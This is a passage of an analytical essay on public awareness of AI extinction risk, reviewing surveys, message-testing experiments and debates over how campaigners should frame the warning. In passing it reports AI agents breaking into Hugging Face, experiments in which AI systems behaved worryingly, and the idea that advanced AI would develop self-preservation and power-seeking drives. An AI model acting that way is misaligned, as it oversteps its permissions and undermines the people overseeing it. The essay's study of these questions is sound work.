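The cheapest way to measure the effect of events better would be to ask the same open question much more often. A monthly survey would have shown whether awareness rose in February, with the advertisements, or in late July. Each survey would also need about 2,000 people, nearly seven times the Observatory's sample, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true rise from 12 to 15 per cent.

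Campaign groups could measure their effect better, because they decide who sees their material. Suppose a group picks forty similar towns and advertises in twenty of them, chosen at random. A pollster asks people in all forty towns what might cause human extinction, before and after the advertisements. A hack that makes national news in the meantime will affect both sets of towns, so if the share of people who name AI rises by 9 points where the advertisements ran and by 6 points elsewhere, the campaign probably caused the extra 3. The group would have to commission the poll from somebody with no stake in the result.

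The effect of books is harder to measure because readers choose them. A researcher could send free copies to a random half of a panel and later compare the two halves, counting everyone who received a copy whether or not they opened it. If she had done this in May 2026 and questioned both halves again in August, she could also have tested whether books prepare people to react to events, by checking whether the hacks alarmed the half with the book more than the other half. Asking respondents where they first heard about the danger is a poor substitute because people forget. Someone who saw a video in March may remember only the headline from July.

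### Awareness among AI specialists

The people who build AI might be expected to know the argument better than the public does. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this by emailing 1,090 people with experience of machine learning, most of them authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. About one in ten replied, giving him 111 responses. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe.)

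Seventy-seven per cent of the specialists surveyed agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate these risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least one in five agreed with both statements. Specialists, like voters, readily endorse a statement of concern when it doesn't require them to give anything up.

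Sixty-three per cent of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence, the technical name for Bostrom's point about staying switched on and gaining resources, or had heard only the name. (Field's summary states that just 21 per cent had heard of it, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) However, 51 per cent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge by themselves in sufficiently advanced AI, so some respondents must have accepted a version of the idea without being familiar with the term.

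Field found that the specialists who knew least about concepts such as instrumental convergence were also the least worried, and suggested that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was weak, at −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. The influence may also run the other way, since researchers who find the subject silly have no reason to read about it.

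The low response rate makes all of these figures less reliable, because people interested in AI safety may have been more willing to answer. An AI safety fellowship programme paid for the survey, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from that programme. But they made up only about 9 per cent of respondents, so they can't account for the 77 per cent by themselves.

### Three announcements that the subject had gone mainstream

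People who work on advanced AI risk have felt at least three times that the subject was finally going mainstream: around 2015, in 2023 and in 2026. The first time, leading AI researchers had signed the Puerto Rico letter and Musk had paid for research. Scientists could now discuss the danger with less embarrassment, but in a Monmouth poll in spring 2015, 30 per cent of Americans said they had never heard of the term artificial intelligence, and only 12 per cent had heard a lot about recent developments.

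In 2023, governments and company heads were publicly discussing the risk that AI could cause human extinction. But when the Existential Risk Observatory surveyed the American public that April, a few weeks after the open letter calling for a pause in advanced AI development, only about one in eight respondents named AI as a likely cause of extinction.

The claim is much stronger for 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 78 per cent of Americans had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, though this doesn't show how many had heard that it might kill everyone. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that encourages people to work on AI risk, believes that large majorities now think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but acknowledges that they don't yet consider the issue extremely important. In the Observatory's August survey, two-thirds of respondents still did not mention AI when listing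 the most likely causes of human extinction.

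## Experiments on which messages change minds

Polls taken months apart cannot isolate the effect of one message, so some researchers ask people for their views, show them an article, video or slogan, and ask again. Kestin and Soares did this with a live talk at Harvard. Other researchers add a control group, which answers the same questions without seeing the message. If they assign people to the groups at random and the groups then answer differently, the message probably caused the difference.

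Without a control group, a change in someone's answers is harder to interpret. Suppose Ruth, the hypothetical bus driver, lists three possible causes of human extinction and leaves out AI. A researcher then shows her a video about AI wiping out humanity and asks again. If she now lists AI, the video may have persuaded her, or she may have guessed what the researcher hoped to hear, or she may have written down the last thing anyone mentioned to her.

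A control group doesn't correct for participants guessing the study's aim, because its members see no message that could reveal it. The setting is also artificial, since researchers pay participants to read to the end, while someone who comes across the same article on a phone may stop after a few seconds. Participants usually answer the second set of questions within minutes of reading, so their answers can't show whether the effect lasts or whether anyone will act on it.

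### Early tests with articles and videos

Georgiadis (2023), in *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, tested news articles and videos on 500 American and Dutch adults, recruited through Prolific, in ten surveys of 50 people each. She worked with the Existential Risk Observatory, which had an interest in finding that informing people works.

Georgiadis counted participants as more aware if they added AI to their list of likely causes of extinction or moved it higher. Between 26 and 64 per cent did so, depending on the item, with an average of 40 per cent. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent, and videos raised it more than articles did.

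She had no control group, and she counted the people who became more aware without subtracting those who moved AI down the list. One reader of the summary also objected to the sample, pointing out that Prolific's users are more liberal and educated than the public, and that 74 per cent of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

The Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise in April 2023 with 350 Americans, again assigning 50 people to each of seven new items. This time it also asked people to rate their concern from 0 to 10. Concern rose by 1.5 points after items from The Economist and CNN, and by 0.7 and 0.9 points after two from Fox News. Yudkowsky's blunt TIME article demanding a halt produced the largest rise in the average estimate of extinction risk, 11 points. A milder TIME article by Roman Yampolskiy and Otto Barten, who runs the Observatory, raised the estimate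 by about 4 points.

The Observatory suggested that trusted outlets are more persuasive. More than 80 per cent of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN and TIME, compared with an average of about 58 per cent for Fox News. Awareness rose among roughly half of the 200 people who saw the four most effective items and about 30 per cent of the 100 who saw the Fox items. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but choosing the best four items after seeing the results makes it look larger.

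However, the items differed in content as well as outlet. The Fox video covered the White House's response to concerns about AI, while The Economist's item explained how to stop AI "going rogue". To isolate the effect of trust, a researcher would have to show everyone the same report but attribute it to different outlets.

In the first round, a CNN clip about Stephen Hawking did much better than people's trust in CNN would predict. A commenter on Otto's online post of the results noticed that most of the clip was an interview with James Barrat, who wrote *Our Final Invention*. They thought Barrat's smooth delivery might explain the clip's success, since a CNBC item that was mostly about Hawking had an unremarkable effect. This is a guess based on two items, but it suggests that a good speaker may be more persuasive than a famous name.

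Noah Wilson, who favours more public outreach, reported a similar result from a pilot study. His participants read a three-minute article based on an analogy by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which a child inherits a huge company and has to hire an adult to run it but cannot tell which applicants are honest. Afterwards, 52 per cent became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56 per cent became more supportive of federal regulation.

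### Fear, hope and faith in regulation

An Oxford master's student who published her results under the name Johanna used a stronger design, randomly assigning 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles. All three explained that future AI might cause a catastrophe through misuse or by getting out of control. One described only the dangers, another emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

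The frightening article raised people's assessment of existential risk the most. On a scale from 1 to 7, 9 per cent of its readers chose 7, meaning extremely high, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. Its readers were a third as likely as the control group to choose 1. They found it less credible than readers found the other articles, which may have limited its effect, because credibility also raised people's assessment of the risk.

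All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The differences between them were not statistically significant, though an automatic summary on the Effective Altruism Forum presented the hopeful article's higher average as a finding. Readers who thought regulation would work were more likely to support it, and so were readers who felt afraid. Support for a six-month pause in AI development was highest among readers of the frightening article.

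The result for regulation makes sense, since people who believe in a danger have little reason to support a rule they expect to fail. But it is weaker evidence about causes than the comparison between the groups, because Johanna randomly assigned only the articles, not the readers' emotions or beliefs. People who already wanted strict rules may have felt more afraid as they read and had more faith in regulation.

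Another weakness, which Otto pointed out, is that the study used only one article for each emotional tone, so some other property of the articles might explain the differences. Several articles of each kind would have helped. Johanna herself said that she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses and had struggled to choose her statistical methods. She was unusually frank about these faults, but the study's funding is a reason to treat her conclusions with care, since it came from Lightspeed Grants, which supports work on existential risk.

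### Tests with counterarguments and sceptical readers

Katja Grace of AI Impacts and Nathan Young had written up arguments for AI risk and wanted to know how the American public felt about them. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (Grace, 2024) describes the resulting "casual little survey".

In an AI Impacts survey of about 570 people, participants who saw an argument about AI risk on its own raised their estimate of the risk by an average of only 1.3 per cent. When counterarguments accompanied the argument, participants lowered their estimate more often than they raised it. Answers also changed depending on whether participants typed a number, moved a slider or pressed a button, which makes it harder to compare averages from different studies. These findings come from PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, a summary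 written by a language model, so they deserve some caution.

Grace's survey is a useful check because its result was unflattering to the people who ran it. If it is right, tests that present only one side overstate a message's effect in public, where readers also hear from AI companies and sceptics. The Harvard audience also heard counterarguments and still became more worried, but Soares was there to answer them.

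Specialists were harder to persuade. Field also had his survey respondents read short passages, including one by Stuart Russell on alignment, which they liked best. Their concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. With 111 people divided between several passages, only a large effect would have been clear.

The most independent test of 2026 came from researchers at New York University and Boston University, with funding from the US National Science Foundation and the South Korean government. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested whether describing AI as though it were a person affects how the public sees it. The researchers also gave 100 Americans recruited through Prolific a "Doomsday" packet, with excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms. They kept the answers of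 the 97 who passed a reading test.

These readers rated AI's effect on society much more negatively afterwards. The results were about 147,000 times more probable if views had changed than if they had not. This ratio, called a Bayes factor, measures the strength of the evidence rather than the size of the change.

Readers also lost some confidence that testing could make AI safe, with a Bayes factor of about 37. However, Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the packet and did not vary their order, so some of the change may come from the questions rather than the packet.

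The packet clearly made people more pessimistic about AI, but the evidence was inconclusive on whether it convinced them that people might lose control of AI, which is the danger that the books and open letters describe. With 97 readers, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

The other 718 participants read neutral articles about AI, in which the researchers had either kept or removed phrases such as "how they think". The wording made little or no difference to their opinions. In this experiment, the alarming content had an effect that humanising language alone did not, though critics often object that warnings about AI treat software as a person.

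The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) also found that such warnings raised concern about catastrophe.

### A contest between eighteen messages

The Seismic Foundation asked in October 2025 which messages would make people act, such as by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* describes the test, which covered 1,063 Americans and compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

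Seismic used maximum difference scaling, in which each respondent sees four randomly chosen messages and picks the most and least compelling. Respondents do this 15 times, seeing each message a little more than three times on average. Messages that people often pick as most compelling get high scores, and a message that they pick equally often as most and least compelling gets a score of zero. The method works well for ranking because respondents have to choose between messages and can't rate them all as important.

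Jobs scored highest, followed by children. The three messages about children also had the most consistent scores, which suggests that the exact wording mattered less for that theme. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, particularly with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk came last overall. According to the paper's summary, it was the worst theme in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it was worst or second worst in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

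In Seismic's test, people considered other themes more compelling than existential risk. That result doesn't establish Seismic's conclusion that talk of existential risk is ineffective, because a forced choice can't show that a message has no effect. If messages about jobs would persuade 20 per cent of people to sign a petition, and messages about extinction 18 per cent, extinction could still finish last by a wide margin when people have to choose between messages. Seismic also didn't include a group that saw no messages.

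Respondents were also predicting their own behaviour, and Seismic's focus groups give reason to doubt those predictions. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The highest-scoring theme may therefore produce fewer petitions than its score suggests.

Seismic offers several psychological reasons for the poor result: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to care about dangers unlike anything in their own lives. It acknowledges having no direct experimental evidence that these affect opinions about AI. The first reason fits badly with Johanna's study, in which readers of the frightening article were more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information and talk to others about the risks. The article's lower credibility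 might still reflect some resistance.

The people who ran the test had an interest in messages that work. Seismic Foundation describes itself as dedicated to "making responsible AI a human priority" in *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), a press release for an earlier survey. Seismic's co-authors on the test came from Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. Marketing specialists may be inclined to conclude that a cause needs better marketing. But the people who ran this test take the risk of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious wish to find the public unmoved by it.

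### Why the results are compatible

The table compares what the main studies asked participants to judge.

| Study | What participants judged | Compared with | Result for warnings of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgiadis | Chance that AI causes extinction | Their own earlier answers | Up 6.8 points on average |
| Existential Risk Observatory, April 2023 | Their own concern, from 0 to 10 | Their own earlier answers | Up 0.7 to 1.5 points, depending on the item |
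| Johanna | Level of existential risk, from 1 to 7 | A control group | Higher, most of all after the frightening article |
| Hou and colleagues | AI's effect on society | Their own earlier answers | More negative |
| *From Catastrophic to Concrete* | Which message would make them act | Messages on other themes | Last of six themes |

Seismic's result is compatible with the others, because Seismic measured whether the danger moves people more than other worries do, while the other studies measured whether people come to see more danger than they did before. Ruth could read an article, raise her estimate of the risk of extinction from 2 to 10 per cent, and still choose the message about her grandson's chatbot when asked what would make her write to her MP. The poll that Jain discussed found much the same gap among voters between seeing a danger and being moved by it more than by other worries.

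The studies do not conflict, because Seismic's test could not show that warnings of extinction make people less worried or less willing to act than hearing nothing would.

Dial tests from summer 2026 suggest that current events can make the warning more believable. In a dial test, focus group members turn a dial up or down as they listen to show how they feel about what they hear. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, in late July and August, with separate groups of conservative and liberal men and women.

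In the first round, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Engagious then replaced the three men's warnings with a simple account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Engagious reported that this version had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that participants no longer dismissed the future dangers as scaremongering.

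The two rounds were not a controlled experiment, because Engagious also rewrote other parts of the script between them and, in the second, admitted that the danger sounds like science fiction. It gives no number of participants, no scores and no client. It was clearly looking for a message that would build support for regulation, and the rival script in favour of rapid progress contained what Engagious itself called "weak arguments". The difference between the rounds is a useful lead, but a proper test would randomly assign people to hear about either the executives or the break-in.

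The result fits Seismic's explanation that people struggle with unprecedented dangers. Seismic ran its contest nine months before the break-in, so existential risk might do better if the contest were repeated.

Most of the participants had not heard of the Hugging Face incident before their session, even though the second round took place in mid-August. A few focus groups can't show whether the same was true of the public generally, but if it was, the break-in may explain less of that month's rise in unprompted awareness than the Existential Risk Observatory guessed.

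Engagious also found that participants supported six specific policies, including government testing of AI systems and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives accepted particular rules more readily than the idea of "more regulation". A campaign for testing requirements may therefore not have to convince anyone of the extinction risk, although a campaign for a ban on superintelligence probably does.

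### Whether the effect lasts

None of these tests of warnings about AI followed up with participants weeks later. Georgiadis assumed, based on earlier research, that about half of such an effect tends to persist. Two large research projects on persuasion, which did not test warnings about AI, found less encouraging results.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed politics with a chatbot for an average of nine minutes. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate effect on their opinions remained. A written message from the same AI model had a smaller immediate effect than the conversation. Most warnings about AI risk reach people as something to read or watch rather than as a conversation.

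*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) followed up with 2,782 people, who rated their attitudes again after 5 to 10 months (median 10). In two of its studies, the effect of a conversation with AI fell from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the effect of a conversation with a skilled human persuader fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

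If the 6.8-point rise in Georgiadis's study faded at the same rates as the chatbots' effects, it would shrink to between 2 and 3 points after a month and to about 1 point after ten months. The comparison is rough, because people may remember new information about an unfamiliar danger for longer than they keep a changed opinion about a familiar political issue. They may also keep hearing the warning from other sources, which would renew the effect. A campaign that reaches the same people every month should lose less of its effect to forgetting than a single talk or article.

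Evidence about behaviour is scarcer still. Johanna asked what people intended to do over the next six months, but didn't check whether they did it. In one of the studies comparing AI with human persuaders, participants talked to a chatbot or a professional fundraiser, then decided how much of a small bonus to give to the charity Save the Children. About four and a half months later, they made a new decision about donating, and neither conversation had a detectable effect on it. Seismic could have measured action cheaply by ending its survey with a real petition and counting the signatures.

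## Whether more voices strengthened or weakened the warning

People forget much of a warning within months unless something reminds them of it, which is a reason to want many groups repeating it. But repetition helps only if listeners recognise the warning as the same one. By 2026 Americans could hear about advanced AI from a philosopher, a senator, the head of an AI company and a protester, who all wanted different things. People who take the danger seriously have argued since the mid-2010s about whether such variety helps them.

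### The case for reinforcement

One premise is that independent sources add credibility. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the warning is true, and that an expert is three times as likely to give the warning if it is true as if it is false. One expert's warning should raise her estimate to about 14 per cent. Three experts who reached their views separately should raise it to about 59 per cent. But if two of them are only repeating the third, her estimate should stay at about 14 per cent.

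The institutes of the mid-2010s, which shared donors and knew one another's work, fell in between. Khatchadourian's (2015) New Yorker profile of Bostrom, *The Doomsday Invention*, reported that newer institutes had made the ideas in *Superintelligence* more respectable, because people such as the astrophysicist Martin Rees had credentials that early enthusiasts lacked. Rees wrote that nobody knew where the boundary lay between what may happen and what will remain science fiction, so his support added more to the warning's respectability than to the evidence for it.

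Another premise is that different messengers reach different people. This is hard to dispute, since someone who watches SciShow may never read The American Conservative.

People who think more voices strengthened the warning also assume that moderates get a better hearing when blunter campaigners are speaking too, which sociologists call a radical flank effect. An official who would once have rejected compulsory safety testing may find it reasonable after meeting campaigners who want AI development stopped altogether. Blunter campaigners can also hurt moderates, because officials may judge moderates by the most extreme people who share their concern. After the attack on Altman's house, industry figures blamed the rhetoric of "doomers" in general.

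If these premises hold, each new group should make the warning more believable, carry it further and make moderate demands easier to grant.

### The case for dilution

The opposing argument starts from the fact that an institute needs grants, invitations and the trust of officials, so its staff have a reason to describe the danger more mildly in public than in private. Bostrom chose his words for his audience. Khatchadourian noticed that when Bostrom spoke to AI researchers at the Royal Society in 2015, he avoided talk of existential risk and first assured them that it would be tragic if machine intelligence were never fully developed. He meant this, and he did press them to consider the danger of building AI without thinking about its ethics. But someone who hadn't read his book could have left without learning that he feared extinction.

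Groups also ask for different things. A minister who hears requests for safety tests, a pause and a treaty in the same week may decide that the experts haven't agreed on what to do, and wait until they have.

The term "AI safety" also causes confusion, because it can mean stopping a superintelligence from killing everyone, keeping a chatbot from harming a teenager, or protecting jobs. One reader of Transformer objected to an article that seemed to count struggling graduates among the people AI safety should represent, because the reader considered the job market part of AI governance, a much broader subject. If one name covers all these aims, a government can pass a law on chatbots, call it AI safety, and appear to have answered people worried about extinction.

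On this view, each added voice makes the subject more familiar and the warning weaker. Both arguments can be right, because more people may hear the warning, but in a milder form.

### Bostrom on the publicity for his book

Early in 2015, a few months after Musk recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2015) complained in *A Difficult Topic* that people tend to assimilate any complex new idea "to a familiar cliché", and that many of them wanted to talk about science-fiction films. He thought the most useful step was to enlarge the tiny field of research on controlling a superintelligence, so that talented people would already be in place when the problem became clearer.

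That May, The Register (2015) quoted him on the "delicate balance" he was trying to keep. He wanted to point out a big problem that almost everyone had ignored, and he saw that as quite different from saying that technology is bad and should stop.

A year later he thought the subject had enough attention. *Artificial intelligence*, a Financial Times interview (Thornhill, 2016), reports that he thought the public debate was developing in a healthy way, partly thanks to him. He didn't think the world needed "just ringing the bell and screaming". He also thought it was too early for governments to regulate advanced AI.

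Bostrom explained his reasons more fully in another interview, Fitch's *Letter from Utopia*. One aim of the book had been to draw attention to the danger, and he felt he had achieved it, so he thought the field no longer needed more concern. He was thinking mainly of technical researchers, funders and influential people in AI. Awareness among the general public was still low years later, when only 7 per cent of people in the Existential Risk Observatory's first survey named AI as a likely cause of extinction.

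He also worried about how AI developers would react. If they felt that people were painting them as villains, they might "close rank" and deny any risk to avoid giving their critics ammunition. He thought this would make dialogue impossible, but said it hadn't happened yet.

It has only partly happened since. Political committees backed by AI companies attack "doomers", but many employees of such companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* even though protesters had been gathering outside their offices. Blunt outside criticism doesn't seem to have stopped employees from voicing concern.

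Bostrom had mixed feelings about working with people who had other worries. More AI researchers were taking up immediate problems such as privacy and unemployment, and he told Khatchadourian that he feared these would "swallow up" concern for the longer term. But he also said that forming ties with those researchers might be useful, because it would make the long-term danger part of a larger range of problems to work on. Campaigners were still arguing over both points a decade later.

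### The fidelity model

Many people who worked on AI risk belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible using evidence and reasoning. One of its main organisations, the Centre for Effective Altruism, had doubts about publicity. In *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, Vaughan (2017) ranked ways of communicating by how much of the original message survives. A sentence whispered from player to player in the game of telephone ends up very different, whereas a forwarded email reaches the last person as an exact copy.

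According to Vaughan, fidelity depends on how many ideas a channel can carry, how deeply it can cover them, how much feedback the audience can give, and whether the setting helps people change their minds. A heated political argument on Twitter does badly on all four, while a long private conversation does well. Vaughan's main example was "earning to give", the idea that some people can do the most good by taking a well-paid job and donating much of their income. A philosopher had set out its complications in a 15-page paper, but one newspaper headline read "Join Wall Street. Save the world."

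A distorted message may do more harm than silence. Vaughan used a model by Cotton-Barratt, who later worked at FHI, that separates awareness (how much people know about an idea) from inclination (how favourably they regard it). Publicity that raises only awareness can win some supporters quickly. But it may put off people who would have accepted a better version if they had met it first, leaving the movement smaller than it could have been.

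Vaughan also discussed dilution, the worry that effective altruism would gradually come to mean something close to ordinary opinion. Vaughan was unsure how serious this was but expected low-fidelity publicity to make it much worse. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Models of Community Building* therefore recommends relying less on mass media and more on in-person meetings, local work and detailed research.

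Members of the movement disputed this policy. *Revisiting EA's media policy* argued that the movement had adopted it too quickly, without discussing the trade-offs. Shakeel Hashim, then the centre's new head of communications, agreed with many of the criticisms and planned to deal with the media much more actively. *Why we're getting the fidelity model wrong* accepted the model but argued that an official presence on social media was still important.

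Vaughan was writing about effective altruism in general, and the model fits AI risk less well because it depends on a movement being able to decide whether the public hears about its ideas. Musk, Hawking and the makers of the *Terminator* films had already described dangerous machines to far more people than any institute could reach, so silence from the institutes would have left the subject to them. The central claim about AI risk can also be shortened with less distortion than earning to give can. A headline can convey Bostrom's conclusion that a superintelligent machine could kill everyone, even though it omits most of his reasoning. The policy made sense for a field that needed to recruit a few hundred able researchers, but it is a poor guide for a campaign that needs votes.

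### The fear that success had come too early

In 2023, after the heads of the leading AI companies had signed the statement on extinction, one person who shared their concern argued that the publicity might have worked too well and too soon. The writer thought AI capable of causing extinction was probably more than ten years away. If so, everybody would still be alive in 2028, and AI would be bringing many benefits and some ordinary harms. People would remember 2023 as a false alarm, and the politicians who had taken it seriously would be embarrassed. It would then be harder to get anyone to listen again, at a time when the real danger might be approaching.

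The writer advised campaigners to say openly that nobody knows when the danger will come, and not to gloat about winning an argument they could lose again within five years. The writer also advised them not to quarrel with researchers who study present harms, because those researchers would probably look right in the meantime.

One reader replied that AI would be doing such impressive things by 2033 that few people would think the warnings foolish. Another thought impressive products would make matters worse, because if they were useful and seemed harmless, people would say the "doomers" had tried to hold back something wonderful.

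By late 2026 no such embarrassment had occurred. Public awareness was higher than in 2023, and the hacking incidents of summer 2026 had made the danger easier to believe in. But it is too early to dismiss the argument, because those incidents fell far short of extinction and the argument was about what happens if years pass without a catastrophe. Having many voices makes the problem worse, because one speaker's failed prediction can discredit others who never made it. If 2030 passes quietly, critics will quote Coxon's warning about the end of the decade against speakers who gave no date.

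### Alfour's charge against the policy groups

In February 2026, Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's plan for briefing lawmakers, made the harshest version of the charge that the field had softened its warning. He blamed what he called the Spectre, a field-wide habit of finding clever reasons not to tell people plainly that AI may kill them.

In Alfour's examples, a worried investor puts money into Anthropic, a programmer joins a company's safety team or an organisation that tests models, and a policy specialist joins a think tank that hardly ever mentions extinction to politicians. Each choice is defensible, but he argued that together they left the public and its leaders uninformed until ten years too late. Many policy groups worried about staying inside the Overton window, the range of ideas that politicians can discuss without seeming extreme. He thought they should not have worried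 about it until they had tried telling politicians the facts.

Alfour also objects to the silence on moral grounds. He thinks people at a policy organisation who believe that AI may cause extinction are being dishonest if they don't make that abundantly clear, whether or not doing so would work.

Alfour's readers were divided. The executive director of CeSIA, a French group that also tries to raise awareness, was impressed by his 112 signatures. The critic who had examined them replied that such a sweeping accusation needs proof that Alfour's method works better than smaller steps, such as winning support for the government's AI Security Institute or improving how people test models.

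Another reader thought that the work Alfour criticised had made Alfour's own work easier, because without years of technical research, companies could tell politicians that there was no evidence of danger. A speech on superintelligence by Ben Lake, an MP whom ControlAI had met, supports this. Alfour regards organisations that test AI systems as a distraction, but one of them, Apollo, supplied some of Lake's best material, experiments in which AI systems had behaved in worrying ways.

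A more sceptical reader argued that politicians might sign a vague statement after one briefing, but would have to accept the whole argument before passing a law that stops companies making a great deal of money. The reader added that many important people seemed to have read Yudkowsky and Soares by then, and little had changed. Alfour answered that he wants to lead politicians through a series of public acts, each harder and more important than the last. The British lawmakers' letter of September 2026 in favour of a ban fits his plan.

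Some people stay quiet because they are unsure. One reader found the arguments for catastrophe fairly solid but was troubled that so many others thought them absurd. The reader also disliked the controls on computers and private life that a real ban might require. Alfour's charge of dishonesty doesn't apply to this reader, who was not concealing a firm belief.

ControlAI once campaigned against deepfakes. One critic called that campaign misleading and suspected its real purpose was to slow AI down. Alfour denied it was misleading and said he had mentioned it in his essay as the kind of short campaign his group had moved on from.

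Alfour is right that some groups chose milder words to seem respectable, and MIRI had made the same complaint. But he hasn't shown that plain speech would have worked ten years earlier, before lawmakers could try a capable chatbot themselves.

### Whether to begin with extinction

In mid-2026 a technology entrepreneur new to the field gave nearly the opposite advice. The entrepreneur accepted that catastrophic risk matters and that ControlAI's private briefings were valuable, but thought it was a mistake to start with extinction when addressing the general public.

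The main evidence was a trial published that March by the Social Change Lab, a research group. The group randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. Environmental harms scored 100 on its index, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. Unlike the Seismic Foundation's contest between messages, the trial also measured some actual behaviour, and over a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

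The petition figure covers readers of every message, so it doesn't show how many people signed after reading about extinction. The top item in the index scores exactly 100, so the index probably measures each harm against the highest-scoring one. If so, extinction's score of 14, like Seismic's ranking, can't show whether the extinction message moved people more than no message would have.

The entrepreneur also compared PauseAI's march of about 300 people in London with a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, which collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The comparison is unfair to the marchers, because signing a petition takes less time than marching and the townspeople had one nearby building to oppose. But it suggests that people act more readily when they can see what they might win.

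The entrepreneur's plan depends on a narrow concern leading to broad rules, as happened with Britain's Online Safety Act. After Molly Russell's death, her father spoke publicly about the harmful material that Instagram's algorithm had shown her. The law went well beyond that concern, adding age checks and a regulator that can extend its codes without new legislation. Anger about children and chatbots might similarly produce independent inspectors, incident reports and compulsory testing, which a government could later apply to the most powerful systems. The entrepreneur thinks the evidence shows this can happen, but admits that nobody has proved it for advanced AI.

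One reader of this proposal thought the arguments for extinction risk were wrong and refused to join a movement devoted only to them, but would join one about harms already visible. Such a person could help win rules on testing, but not a worldwide halt.

Another commentator blamed excessive caution for wasting the publicity around *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The commentator had received nine emails about AI safety in one week, averaging 2,699 words, and thought hardly any voter would read such things. The commentator argued that the book's title had caught people's attention, but others in the field responded with caveats and less frightening scenarios when they should have joined in the alarm. But many of those people disagreed with the book's claim that everyone would die, so they could not honestly have joined in.

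### A broader base and its price

An April 2026 article in Transformer argued for a wider coalition. It describes an imaginary family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about new AI policies at his office, and a company is building a data centre behind the local school. A teenager uses ChatGPT for unknown purposes, and an older child wants to leave college to work in construction. Sherman, the video producer from Baltimore, would recruit all of them. He described AI safety as a set of islands that need an ocean to connect them.

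A wider membership might also make the movement easier to trust. Richard Ngo, who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, said that outsiders can't easily tell how far to trust the field's stated motives when acting on them tends to lead to the same results as deliberately seeking power. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, said by way of comparison that if people who were extremely worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might suspect something was going wrong. Parents and trade unionists with no connection to the laboratories wouldn't face that suspicion.

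McCoy of Humans First thinks the various worries have a common cause, a group of billionaires whom nobody can hold to account. He calls job losses, surveillance, harm to children and data centres the "symptoms", and believes that people who warn of extinction have been describing the same problem from another angle.

This is the weakest step in the case for a broad coalition. Yudkowsky and Soares fear a machine that nobody can control, which would be just as dangerous if a public university built it. A government could take over the laboratories without reducing that danger. The Transformer reader who objected to stretching the term "AI safety" similarly argued that a machine acting against its overseers is not an extension of concentrated power. The coalition could still work if its members agreed on particular rules for different reasons, but they would have to know where their agreement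 ended.

Another reader worried that the article featured Bernie Sanders so prominently, and thought a purely left-wing movement would never persuade a right-wing administration. Conservatives might respond to the danger of extinction, or to the prospect of mass unemployment leaving people unable to improve their lives through hard work. But campaigners would have to make the case in terms conservatives recognise, or it would look like another activist cause. YouGov's figures give this worry some support, since concern that AI could end humanity has risen among American liberals but not among conservatives.

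Broadening the movement might also be unpleasant for its present members. One reader reported that colleagues ostracise outsiders who join these organisations without expecting doom, or make them feel crazy.

### What each case predicts

If new groups reinforce the warning more than they dilute it, more people should associate AI with extinction as the number of groups grows, and moderate demands should gain support. If they dilute it more, people should hear a lot about AI but associate it mainly with other topics, and agree with the warning without doing much about it.

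The survey trends fit both predictions. Unprompted awareness rose to 34 per cent by August 2026, but AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues among American voters that September. The message tests don't settle the question either. Single warnings usually raised concern, but extinction came last when themes were tested against each other, and none of the tests varied the number of speakers or whether they agreed.

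The entrepreneur cited another figure that would suggest the warning had been diluted. The Seismic Foundation, which surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries, reported that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67 to 36 per cent in two years, while warnings of extinction became more common. The fall is steep enough to suggest that the questions or the samples differed. It also fits poorly with the Existential Risk Observatory's American series, although someone can name AI as a danger without being worried about it.

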